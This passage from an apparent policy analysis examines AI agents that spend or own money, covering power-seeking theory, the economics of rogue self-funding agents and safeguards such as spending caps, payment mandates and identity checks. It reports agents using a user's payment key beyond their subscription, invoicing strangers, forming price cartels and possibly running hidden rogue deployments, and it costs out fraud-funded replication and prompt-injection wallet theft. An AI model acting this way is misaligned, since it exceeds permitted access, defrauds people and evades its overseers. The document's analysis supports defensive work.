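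AI seems to have sped up research less than one might expect from these figures. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A month earlier, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

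Both could be right if compute is a bottleneck. In the example with a = 0.5 and r = −1, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises research output by only a third. A laboratory can have researchers who each get twice as much done and still make progress much less than twice as fast. (Anthropic's compute was growing during this period, so the real calculation is more complicated.)

### Would it help to remove human approval?

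An agent with its own budget wouldn't have to wait for a manager to approve each purchase. How much this speeds up its work depends mainly on how long the experiments take. Suppose an experiment runs for five days, the agent needs half a day to prepare it and read the results, and a manager takes half a day to approve the cost. Without the approval, each cycle takes five and a half days instead of six, so the agent could run 9% more cycles in a year.

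A laboratory that is short of chips would gain even less from faster approval. Its chips run other experiments while a proposal waits, so approving proposals faster only makes the queue for chips longer.

Waiting for approval slows short experiments much more than long ones. If each experiment takes an hour and approval for the next takes four, removing the wait makes the work five times as fast. But the agent doesn't need to own the money, because a manager can achieve almost the same speedup by approving a budget for the whole series in advance, much as a company sets the limit on an agent's payment card.

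Approval also prevents waste, which does more harm when compute is scarce. If removing approval allowed 9% more cycles but led agents to waste 10% of the chips, the laboratory would be slightly worse off. Waste on that scale seems plausible given the Codex agent that started 826 child tasks and the Amazon coding job that went 860% over budget.

Other human steps may cause longer delays than budget approval. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an agent with its own money would still have to wait for that review. Anthropic expects that if AI eventually took over every step of the research, only compute would limit the pace. A budget for chips would then matter a lot, but the laboratory could provide it without letting the agent own it.

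### What money can't hurry

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a risk analysis from October 2026, lists things that could limit how fast AI improves itself, including energy, data, hardware, the rate of experiments and human decisions. Money eventually helps with all of these limits, but some take a long time to ease however much a buyer spends.

Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If ten experiments must run in order and each takes two weeks, the series takes 20 weeks. A laboratory with ten times as many chips could run ten such series at once, but each would still take 20 weeks. It could shorten each run by using more chips, but only until the chips spent most of their time exchanging data. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard growth model leaves out these delays. With enough researchers, the model predicts almost instant progress, which is impossible if researchers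 have to wait for results.

Running more projects at once also leads to duplication. Growth models account for this with a number, λ, that sets how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this term and also separates two effects of better AI, which can do more research with each chip and can take over tasks that only humans could do before. Buying more chips adds AI labour of the existing kind but doesn't directly reduce the number of tasks that still need a person.

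Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of data would slow AI development. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, although they also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data. Forethought argues that a lack of data won't prevent a software intelligence explosion, because better software can learn the same things from fewer examples. An agent with money could license archives or pay experts to write new material, but it would still have to wait five years for data on how a new five-year project turned out.

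Hardware also has long lead times, but trust may be the hardest of these to buy. The most valuable AI research uses private code, unreleased models and large clusters, and a laboratory has strong reasons not to give an outside agent access to them. An agent working for the laboratory can earn access gradually, under supervision, but an independent agent has no employer to vouch for it and nobody to hold responsible if it leaks a model. Access could also get harder, since 17 of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI companies or governments to keep more of the systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. An independent agent might then be unable to rent the best of these systems, however much money it had.

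## The dangers of agents that hold resources

An agent could do harm with its money even if that money does little for AI research. The oldest worry is that agents will seek money and compute whatever their task, because both are useful for nearly everything. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have reasons to acquire resources and computing power, protect themselves and keep their goals from changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals.

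Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, illustrate the thesis with Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't value money for its own sake, but more money would let it make more paperclips, and it could make none if somebody switched it off. They also cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers to help with the search.

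The argument has exceptions. *The Selfish Machine* quotes Omohundro's claim that AIs will protect themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". The argument also depends on the system having a fairly stable goal and planning well enough to see what would help achieve it. Even then, it supports predictions only of broad tendencies, not particular actions, just as a chess player can predict that a far stronger program will win but not which moves it will make.

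An agent built to fund itself seeks money because its developer told it to. Instrumental convergence matters more for agents given other tasks, such as the Codex agent that found its user's pay-as-you-go key when the subscription ran out.

### Taking resources that cost nothing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model. It divides the world into regions, and the agent chooses an action in each region at every step. Some actions require resources and some produce them. At the end, the agent scores the final state of each region, and its total utility is

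U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever possible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

Suppose the agent plans to leave such a region alone, but the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that yields new resources and eventually replaces the ones it uses. For example, solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to build them. If the agent can spare the resources to start, adding the cheap lunch to its plan can't lower its total utility, and raises it whenever the new resources let the agent do something better elsewhere.

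Suppose an agent has ten chips that each check one proof a day, and it can reach five idle chips in somebody else's data centre. If it cares only about the number of proofs it checks, its best plan uses all 15 chips. If it also dislikes trespassing, it would leave the five chips alone only if that dislike outweighed five more proofs a day.

In the model, agents also trade, but only while they gain more from it than from taking things by force. That depends on what they lose by using force, which the model doesn't specify. The model's agent knows the result of every action and finds the best plan without effort. Real owners defend their chips, and a host can close the account of a customer who causes trouble. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite writers who argue that cooperation is useful for most goals and that capable systems will therefore behave ethically. That seems plausible for an agent that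 needs many hosts and customers to trust it, but less so for one that can steal without anyone noticing.

### Theorems about keeping options open

The best-known mathematical results on this subject come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

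Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. The first factor keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

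Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of a random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 0.9.

The theorems then compare choices by shuffling which states get which rewards. If the options one choice leaves open include a copy of the options another leaves open, the first choice is better in at least as many shuffles as the second. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its final state and can reach ten final states, one of which is shutdown. If the ten rewards all differ, shutdown is best in only a tenth of the shuffles.

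These results cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Real agents don't act optimally, and they see only part of their surroundings. The theorems also count every shuffle equally, although developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe an environment where gaining power would be a detour for most reward functions.

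Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but the theorems don't cover this. Money also doesn't fit neatly with the idea of keeping options open, because holding cash preserves options but spending it closes some. An agent that wanted to keep its options open might save its money instead of signing a three-year lease on a thousand chips.

### Would a trained agent behave this way?

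The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found much weaker tendencies in an agent with randomly chosen desires. Such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires the same or give it more choices later. But Gallow found no bias towards survival, self-improvement or getting resources.

This result assumes that how much the agent likes one outcome is unrelated to how much it likes any other, which is rarely true of real goals. For example, an agent that prefers 1,001 paperclips to 1,000 probably prefers 1,002 to either, so it has a steady reason to want more money.

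Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals. The second, stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third, much stronger claim, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

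Thorstad tests Turner and colleagues' reasoning with a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour entering Dreamland over staying active. Developers could then solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

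He also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about a trained system. A person who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have preferred to rob her, but upbringing made that preference far less likely than wanting to help, and training could do the same for an AI.

As evidence that language models understand such things, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This refusal is weak evidence of how an agent would act, because models don't always follow the principles they state. Claude Fable 5, for example, formed cartels in simulations after calling price-fixing unethical.

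*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence against Gallow and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In Tarsney's model, each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. An agent with random goals is more likely to take one choice over another if it offers all the same lotteries and some more, and is practically certain to take it if it widens the range in every direction. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might widen the range in this way.

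Such an agent would also accept some risk to get more power. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing its task, and extra compute would raise this to 65%. If shutdown means failure, the agent will accept any chance of shutdown below 7.7% to get the compute.

But Tarsney acknowledges that few real choices are so simple. An agent that spends $1,000 on chips can't spend it on data, and each purchase gives the agent some options that the other doesn't. To predict which one the agent will choose, we have to know something about its goals. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be more useful for predicting agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which no known agent is close to doing.

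Other philosophers take a middle position. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without wiping out its neighbours. In an online discussion, Elstner accepts that Turner's theorems describe a population of possible agents rather than one trained agent, but points to later work by Krakovna that applies more directly to trained agents.

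Much of this disagreement is about catastrophe, but an agent can do plenty of harm with much smaller aims. Thorstad's objections are strong against the claim that trained agents will probably try to disempower humanity, but much weaker against the claim that some agents will take a password or a few idle chips to finish a job, since agents have already done similar things.

Natural selection might also make agents more acquisitive. *The Selfish Machine* describes Hendrycks's argument that competition between AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in success). Self-funding agents that copied themselves could meet them too, because those that kept more of their earnings could pay for more copies. But selection works more slowly than a developer, who can rewrite an agent in an afternoon. In the earlier growth example, the number of units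 took 78 days to double.

### Could rogue agents reach a dangerous size?

In a 2024 analysis for METR, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents becoming very numerous. They estimated that a 5% share of one email-fraud market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and treated 10,000 H100 equivalents as a dangerous scale. We can use 2026 rental prices to check whether that income would pay for that many chips.

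Running 10,000 H100s for a year takes 87.6 million chip-hours, which costs about $252 million at the $2.88 an hour used in the growth example. The table also shows the two October measures of H100 rents and a case where the agents' own purchases raise the price by 40%.

| Rent per H100 per hour | Yearly cost of 10,000 | Size of fraud market in which a 5% share covers the rent |
| --- | --- | --- |
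| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $240 million | $4.8 billion |
| $2.88 (growth example) | $252 million | $5.0 billion |
| $3.53 (advertised rates) | $309 million | $6.2 billion |
| $4.03 ($2.88 plus 40%) | $353 million | $7.1 billion |

So an income of hundreds of millions of dollars would still roughly cover the rent. But fraud has other costs, including failed attempts and payments that banks freeze, and it attracts attention. If the average fraud brought in $100,000, the agents would need about 2,500 victims a year, or seven a day, to pay $252 million in rent. Human criminals, who can use the same models, would compete for those victims.

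The number of agents that 10,000 H100s could run depends on the model. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with ten trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need 125 chips just to hold it, or 128 if the chips come in machines of eight. The 10,000 chips could then hold 78 copies. They could hold 10,000 copies of the eight-billion-weight model from the earlier example, each serving dozens of conversations at once. A rogue population might therefore range from a small group of capable agents to a huge number of fairly weak ones.

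The supply of chips could limit agents more than the rent, as the shortage of early 2026 showed. By November, small clusters of some newer chips were getting cheaper, which would suit agents that rented a few machines from each of many hosts. Growth by legal means would also be slow. At the growth example's starting rate and without competitors, one unit of eight chips would take about 2.2 years to grow to 10,000 chips. If rent were 20% higher, it would take more than ten years.

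### Competing with legitimate buyers

The METR analysis reports internal disagreement about whether rogue agents could compete with legitimate buyers of compute, and METR gave the threat a lower priority. A debate earlier that year had covered many of the same questions. It began when *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argued that people working on AI safety were neglecting the problem. Segerie used a simple form of the break-even condition, in which an agent that reliably earns the hourly price of a GPU can keep running and spreading. Segerie thought the number of agents would probably level off, but that they might be as hard to eliminate as an endemic virus. Segerie put a 60% probability on a gradual loss of control once agents could also hide and resist shutdown.

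One critic replied that rogue agents would have to live on the fringes of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less compute. If they spent large sums, they would have to deceive the police too. The critic was much more worried about the millions of agents that companies would deploy deliberately, some of them on very sensitive work. The critic argued that tests of whether agents can replicate began mainly as a convenient measure of ability, and that people later mistook them for evidence of a major threat.

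Segerie's defenders answered that governments might not react strongly to agents that mostly left people alone, and that shutting them all down would require many countries to cooperate. A rogue agent might also matter more if laboratories agreed to slow down, because it wouldn't take part. The critic replied that a world able to pause its laboratories could also restrict rogue agents.

These positions are closer than they sound. Rogue agents could be very hard to eliminate completely and still have too little compute to compete with a laboratory. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 costs $15 billion a year, about 60 times the rent on 10,000 H100s. The world's stock of AI chips was also doubling about every seven months, so a fixed number of chips loses half its share of the total in that time. (Better software works in the other direction, because it lets the same chips do more.)

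### What the evidence from 2026 changes

Some of the 2026 evidence makes rogue agents seem more likely. Agents improved rapidly on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests between 2023 and 2025. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study judged it plausible that these companies' own agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents at work that nobody has approved or even knows about, and that they might have reasons to do so.

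But METR also concluded that those agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. Such a deployment would use the company's own chips, so it wouldn't need to earn $252 million, unlike the self-funding population that Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered. This supports the critic's view that agents inside companies deserve more attention.

The evidence on earnings also makes the 2024 forecast look less urgent. None of the 23 businesses in the short trials made a profit, so an independent agent would have trouble paying for even one chip legally. However, trials of legal businesses are weak evidence about income from crime. Extortion and fraud don't depend on finding willing customers, which was the hardest part for the agents in those trials. Nobody has tested the assumed 5% share of a fraud market.

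*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes rogue AIs spreading from mid-2026. In the 2026 incidents described earlier, the agents ran at a sponsor's expense, and none shows a self-supporting population. The scenario's date was probably too early, although a small population that paid its bills and avoided attention could exist unnoticed.

### Why cryptocurrency makes harm harder to undo

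Cryptocurrency would make it easier for an agent to avoid attention. Marino and Juels argue that it creates new ways for agents to do harm, even compared with agents that use ordinary bank accounts. Their argument relies on four properties of blockchains:

| Property | What it means | How it could make harm worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereignty | No bank or government controls the network | Nobody can easily stop a payment or freeze a balance |
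| Immutability | The network keeps a permanent record | Nobody can reverse a mistaken or stolen payment |
| Pseudonymity | Accounts have addresses rather than names | Investigators may not know which agent did something, or that it was an agent |
| Trustless transactions | A program pays automatically when someone meets its conditions | Strangers can work for the agent without trusting it |

Marino and Juels imagine a case that combines these dangers. A person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Usually nobody can delete or change such a contract, so it could keep taking victims' money after the agent stops running. Investigators may be unable to trace it to the agent. The agent could also publish a second contract that automatically pays people to commit crimes, and those people might never learn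 that they were working for an AI.

Agents can also lose a lot of money by mistake. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. The sender can generally recover the money only if the recipient gives it back.

Marino and Juels acknowledge several objections. A public record of every payment helps investigators, who can sometimes identify people who exchange coins for ordinary money. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. The Ethereum network has reversed transactions at least once, and some contracts include a way to shut them down. Critics could also say these are familiar blockchain crimes with an AI in place of a person. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale and may commit such crimes even when their owners didn't intend them to.

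That reply is convincing for the pyramid scheme, because a human fraudster knows that the scheme is a crime, but the agent's owner might have given an instruction that seemed harmless. It is less convincing as a claim about entirely new kinds of harm. An agent could cause much of the same damage with a bank account, though a bank would have more chances to stop it.

### Theft and fraud without a rogue agent

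An agent with money is an obvious target for thieves, who may only need to send it a message. In a command injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. Marino and Juels report that an agent called AIxbt sent an attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency after such an attack.

Even an agent that nearly always resists such attacks can be an unsafe place to keep money. Suppose attackers send it 100 hostile messages a day and each has a one in 10,000 chance of working. The agent has a 1% chance of losing its money on any given day, and a 97% chance of losing it at least once in a year. Keeping only a small balance in the agent's wallet limits the size of each loss but doesn't make losses less frequent.

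Agents can also commit fraud while working for honest owners. The Qwen agent that invoiced people who had ordered nothing was following an instruction to make as much money as possible. Marino and Juels connect this kind of behaviour to reward hacking, where an AI finds a harmful shortcut that technically satisfies its objective. They expect cryptocurrency to be a tempting shortcut because money helps with many objectives.

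Punishment also deters an agent less than it deters a person. Suppose a fraud has a 10% chance of being discovered and pays $2,000 if it isn't. A person who would treat a conviction as a $100,000 loss has an expected result of −$8,200 and should stay honest. An agent with no sponsor and $500 in its wallet can lose only the $500, so its expected result is a gain of $1,750. If the agent has a sponsor, the sponsor may have to pay the victims, which gives the sponsor a reason to supervise it.

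### When many agents buy at once

A single agent's purchases rarely affect a market much. But many agents run on the same few models, so they may draw the same conclusion from the same news and place their orders at the same time. Together they can cause a shortage even if each agent behaves sensibly and stays within its budget.

The earlier formula for price impact gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that 2,000 agents each need five H100s for one day in a month, in a market with 100,000 available chips. If they choose their days independently, they will rent about 333 chips on an average day, or 0.33% of the market. With elasticities that add up to 0.25, this raises the price by about 1.3%. If they all choose the same day, they need 10% of the market, and the price rises by 40%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

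The effect is worse if agents treat a rising price as a warning to buy before it rises further. In the earlier example, the elasticities of supply and demand were 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.25. If a tenth of demand came from agents that buy 1% more when the price rises by 1%, the total would fall to 0.13, even though everyone else would still buy less. A new order for 1% of the market would then raise the price by 7.7% instead of 4%. If such agents made up a fifth of demand, the total would fall to 0.01, and even a tiny order could raise the price sharply.

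Human buyers panic too, and some agents would notice the high price and wait. Agents with different tasks, budgets and instructions may behave less alike than those in this example. Agents can also rent at night or move to a cheaper host, which should make prices steadier. The danger is greatest when many agents use the same model with similar instructions and all have a deadline.

Agents can also move prices by persuading people to buy. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent that received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and promoted it until the holding was worth more than $1 million. Such a gain can be hard to cash out, because selling a large holding of an obscure token usually pushes its price down. People who bought because of the promotion could then lose money even though the agent never lied.

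### Who gets the money?

Most agents' earnings belong to their sponsors, so profitable agents could make people who already have money richer. Buyers who can commit to a longer contract pay less for compute. Suppose one owner rents eight H100s on demand at $2.88 per GPU-hour, while another rents eight on a one-year contract at $2.35, SemiAnalysis's figure for March 2026. If each owner's agent earns $700 a day, the first owner keeps $147 a day after paying for compute and the second keeps $249.

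If competition pushed earnings down to $553 a day, the first owner would make nothing, but the second would still make about $102. The second owner needs about $41,000 up front to get the cheaper rate, assuming a 25% advance payment, while the first needs about $16,600. Owners with less cash would therefore go out of business first, even if their agents were just as good.

Customers would also benefit from the competition, paying 21% less for the same work in this example. Whether inequality increases overall depends on who buys the work, who used to do it and who owns the chips. Freelancers who lose their jobs to agents gain little from cheaper freelance work, while owners of scarce chips can collect higher rents without running any agents.

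An agent that keeps its own earnings could accumulate wealth faster than a person, because it doesn't have to buy food or support a family. In the growth example, an agent that reinvests its whole surplus turns one unit into 25 in a year. If an owner takes half the surplus to live on, the agent ends the year with about five. The agent's extra wealth might eventually pay for useful services, but no person would have a clear right to it.

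## Rules and safeguards for agents that spend and own

Most agents still spend a sponsor's money, so a spending limit is the simplest safeguard. But some settings that look like limits don't stop spending. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert only sends a notification, whereas a hard limit makes further requests fail until the next month starts or somebody raises the limit.

Unlike a cap, an automatic refill lets an agent keep spending. Anthropic lets developers buy credit in advance and turn on "auto-reload", which buys more whenever the balance falls below a chosen level. Without auto-reload, an agent stuck in a loop stops when the credit runs out. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, describes a chief executive who discovered that his agent had used $1,000 of tokens in a weekend, from a wallet that charged his card another $1,000 each time it emptied.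 A refill is much safer with a monthly cap. Anthropic also offers a cap on its paid Claude plans, along with an option to set spending to "unlimited".

Hard caps also stop spending only after a delay. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for its Gemini models, and the customer pays for anything the agent spends in that time. At $1 a minute per agent, the delay costs about $10 for one agent and $1,000 for a hundred.

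Even after the cap takes effect, requests already running will finish at the customer's expense, and storage and permanently running servers will keep adding charges, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. Ordinary rented servers are not among them, so this kind of cap wouldn't stop an agent that rents too many, as the DN42 agent did. The cap also lifts automatically at the start of each month, so an agent that nobody has fixed by then can start spending again.

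### How parallel tasks overshoot a cap

An agent that splits its work into parallel tasks can exceed a spending cap even when its software checks the budget before every purchase. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) demonstrates this with three tasks that shared a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Before each model call, the software checked whether the budget had room for the call's estimated cost of 31 units. All three tasks checked at almost the same moment, when the recorded spending was still zero, so all three passed. Each call cost 23 units, for a total of 69.

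Reserving money before the call fixes this problem. The software lets only one task at a time check the budget. The first task reserves 31 units, which leaves 29, so the software refuses the other two tasks. When the first call ends, the software records its cost of 23 units and returns the other 8 to the budget.

| How the software applies the cap | Cap | Tasks that ran | Total spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
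| Each task checks, spends, then records | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Each task reserves 31 first | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| The software gives each task a third of the budget | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| The software gives each task a third of the budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

Khan ran each version 30 times and got the same result every time. The settings made the runs nearly identical, so the results show how the overshoot happens but not how often in practice. The safe methods can also be too strict. In the table, they let only one task run, although two calls would have fitted within 60 units. A refused task would have to wait for the returned money and try again.

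The overshoot grows with the number of tasks. The Codex agent's 826 child tasks cost an estimated $94 each. If they had all checked a $1,000 cap before any recorded its spending, they would all have passed, and the estimated bill would still have been $78,000.

Khan also tested five common ways of limiting agents on a task that kept retrying. All five let spending exceed a two-cent cap in every run. Three limited the number of steps rather than the cost, and two added up the cost only after each call. But for a single agent, a four-line counter that reserved money in advance worked as well as Khan's own specialised software.

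Reserving money ties up more than is usually spent, because the software must allow for an expensive call. Khan's default method set aside about six times the real cost on average, so a company that spends $500 a day from prepaid credit would have to keep about $3,000 reserved. More exact estimates bring the reservation close to the real cost but add one to two seconds to each call. The method is also unreliable for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that a limit on answer length doesn't control.

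A dropped connection can also leave the agent's software unable to determine whether the provider did the work. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that returns the reserved money only if the work definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the system counts the whole reservation as spent. This may overstate the cost, but it keeps the agent from spending the same money twice.

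Letting agents watch their own budgets is a poor substitute for these controls. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more they would need to spend, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at judging their budgets (a correlation of about 0.35). Training improved this skill, so future agents might give useful warnings, but a separate program should still enforce the spending limit.

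### Approvals and signed mandates

A sponsor can also require a person to approve any purchase above a threshold. The threshold needs to apply to the running total as well as to single purchases. Otherwise an agent can buy $300 of server time in four payments of $75 and never reach a $100 threshold. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule, because a host that bills by the hour will split the payments.

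Approving every payment is impractical when the payments are tiny. Jin and colleagues found that x402 payments average 5.5 cents. At that size, an agent that spends $10 a day makes about 180 payments, and a person asked to approve them all would soon stop reading them. The first version of AP2 instead let the user or the merchant demand extra confirmation for a particular purchase.

AP2's mandates let a user approve a purchase in advance. Suppose a user wants an agent to buy running shoes overnight for up to $120. She signs "open" mandates that contain her limits and, ideally, a short expiry time. They also contain the agent's public key, which stops other agents from using them. When the agent finds a pair, the merchant signs the exact order. The agent then signs "closed" mandates containing a hash of that order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.

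AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires merchants and payment companies to check mandates with ordinary code rather than a language model, so nobody can get a bad order accepted by manipulating a model. The mandates and receipts later serve as evidence in a dispute, but the protocol leaves the rules for settling disputes to others. For example, the records can prove that the user authorised a $120 shoe purchase, but they don't determine who should bear the loss if the shoes are fake.

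Valid signatures also don't prove that the agent bought what the user wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) identifies 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rates eight as high risk. For example, an attacker can plant false information in a product listing or a tool's output. The agent might then choose a fraudster's $119 shoes, and the purchase would still pass every signature and limit check.

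Aviv and colleagues carried out attacks covering all eight high-risk threats and showed ways to reduce those threats. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. The results are therefore good evidence that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how well real merchants would resist them.

### Identity checks for payments and compute

Spending controls work only if an agent has a sponsor who wants to use them. An agent without a sponsor would instead face the checks that companies make on new customers. Payment firms have been required to make these checks for years, but cloud companies mostly have not.

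| Place | Banks and payment firms | Cloud companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Banks must collect a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify the customer's identity | No general duty; a 2024 proposal remains unfinished |
| European Union | Anti-money-laundering rules require identity checks, and crypto firms must also collect details of both sides of a transfer | Apparently no general duty |
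| United Kingdom | The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require identity checks, including by crypto exchanges | Apparently no general duty |

Sanctions law applies to cloud companies too, so many screen their customers against lists of banned people and organisations. Cloud companies also usually ask for a payment card, which leaves much of the identity check to the card's issuer. An agent can't pass a bank's checks in its own name, but its sponsor can, and so can someone the agent pays to open an account.

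In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks for cloud computing. The proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records for two years and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. It would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers with a strong programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compared the checks to "Know Your Customer" rules in other industries.

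The department never finalised the proposal, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for reporting AI training, in January 2025. The identity checks came from an older order, 13984, which a March 2026 White House notice still lists without marking it as revoked. The department could therefore probably revive the checks without a new law.

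A related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has made more progress. American export rules restrict sending advanced chips to some countries, but they generally let customers in those countries rent the same chips from data centres elsewhere. The bill would let the Commerce Department restrict such rentals. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

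Sponsors of the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, are mainly concerned about Chinese companies. But the bill's definition of remote access includes access on a "negligent basis", which would give hosts a strong reason to find out who their customers are. The definition also refers to access "by a foreign person", and it is unclear how that wording would apply to an agent that no person controls.

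### What the checks would cost

The Commerce Department estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and keeping the record would take an employee 20 minutes on average. At an illustrative $60 an hour, that is $20 per customer. This is trivial for the buyer in the earlier growth example, who pays $16,589 in advance for eight chips. But it equals four months' rent on a $5-a-month server, so some hosts might raise prices for small customers or stop accepting them.

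The department estimated that compliance would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. That range is too wide to be very informative, and the department acknowledged that it lacked data on small resellers. Even the highest figure equals only about four days of Anthropic's payments for Colossus 1. The software-industry association SIIA (2024) objected that the rule would make American cloud companies less competitive abroad. The department's estimate excludes the cost of lost customers, which could exceed the cost of staff time.

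Identity checks might slow a self-funding agent very little. If the agent paid a person $500 to open each hosting account, the cost of a new unit in the growth example would rise by 3% and the doubling time would lengthen from 78 days to 81. The checks would do much more if the person who lent their name were liable for the agent's actions. They would also help more if hosts shared information, because discovering one account could then lead to every other account opened under the same name.

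### Who pays when an agent overspends or commits fraud

The sponsor usually pays when an agent overspends. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Cloud contracts also hold customers responsible for overspending. Google Cloud customers, for example, must pay for spending that exceeds a cap because of reporting delays. AWS cut the DN42 operator's bill by 71%, but other customers can't count on similar treatment.

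Consumer protections for card payments may not cover an agent's mistakes. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but a person who gives an agent a card has authorised it to spend, though perhaps not on what it bought. AP2's documentation cites this kind of uncertainty about liability as a reason for creating the protocol. Signed mandates suggest a sensible way to divide the losses, in which the user would pay for purchases within the mandate's limits and a merchant or payment firm that accepted a purchase outside them would bear the loss. No law appears to require this yet.

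Liability for fraud is harder to assign, because fraud normally requires somebody who knew that a statement was false. Bottleneck Labs told its Qwen agent to make money but did not tell it to invoice strangers. A victim of such an agent might instead sue the sponsor for negligence, or argue that a business is responsible for what its software tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal accepted the second argument when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

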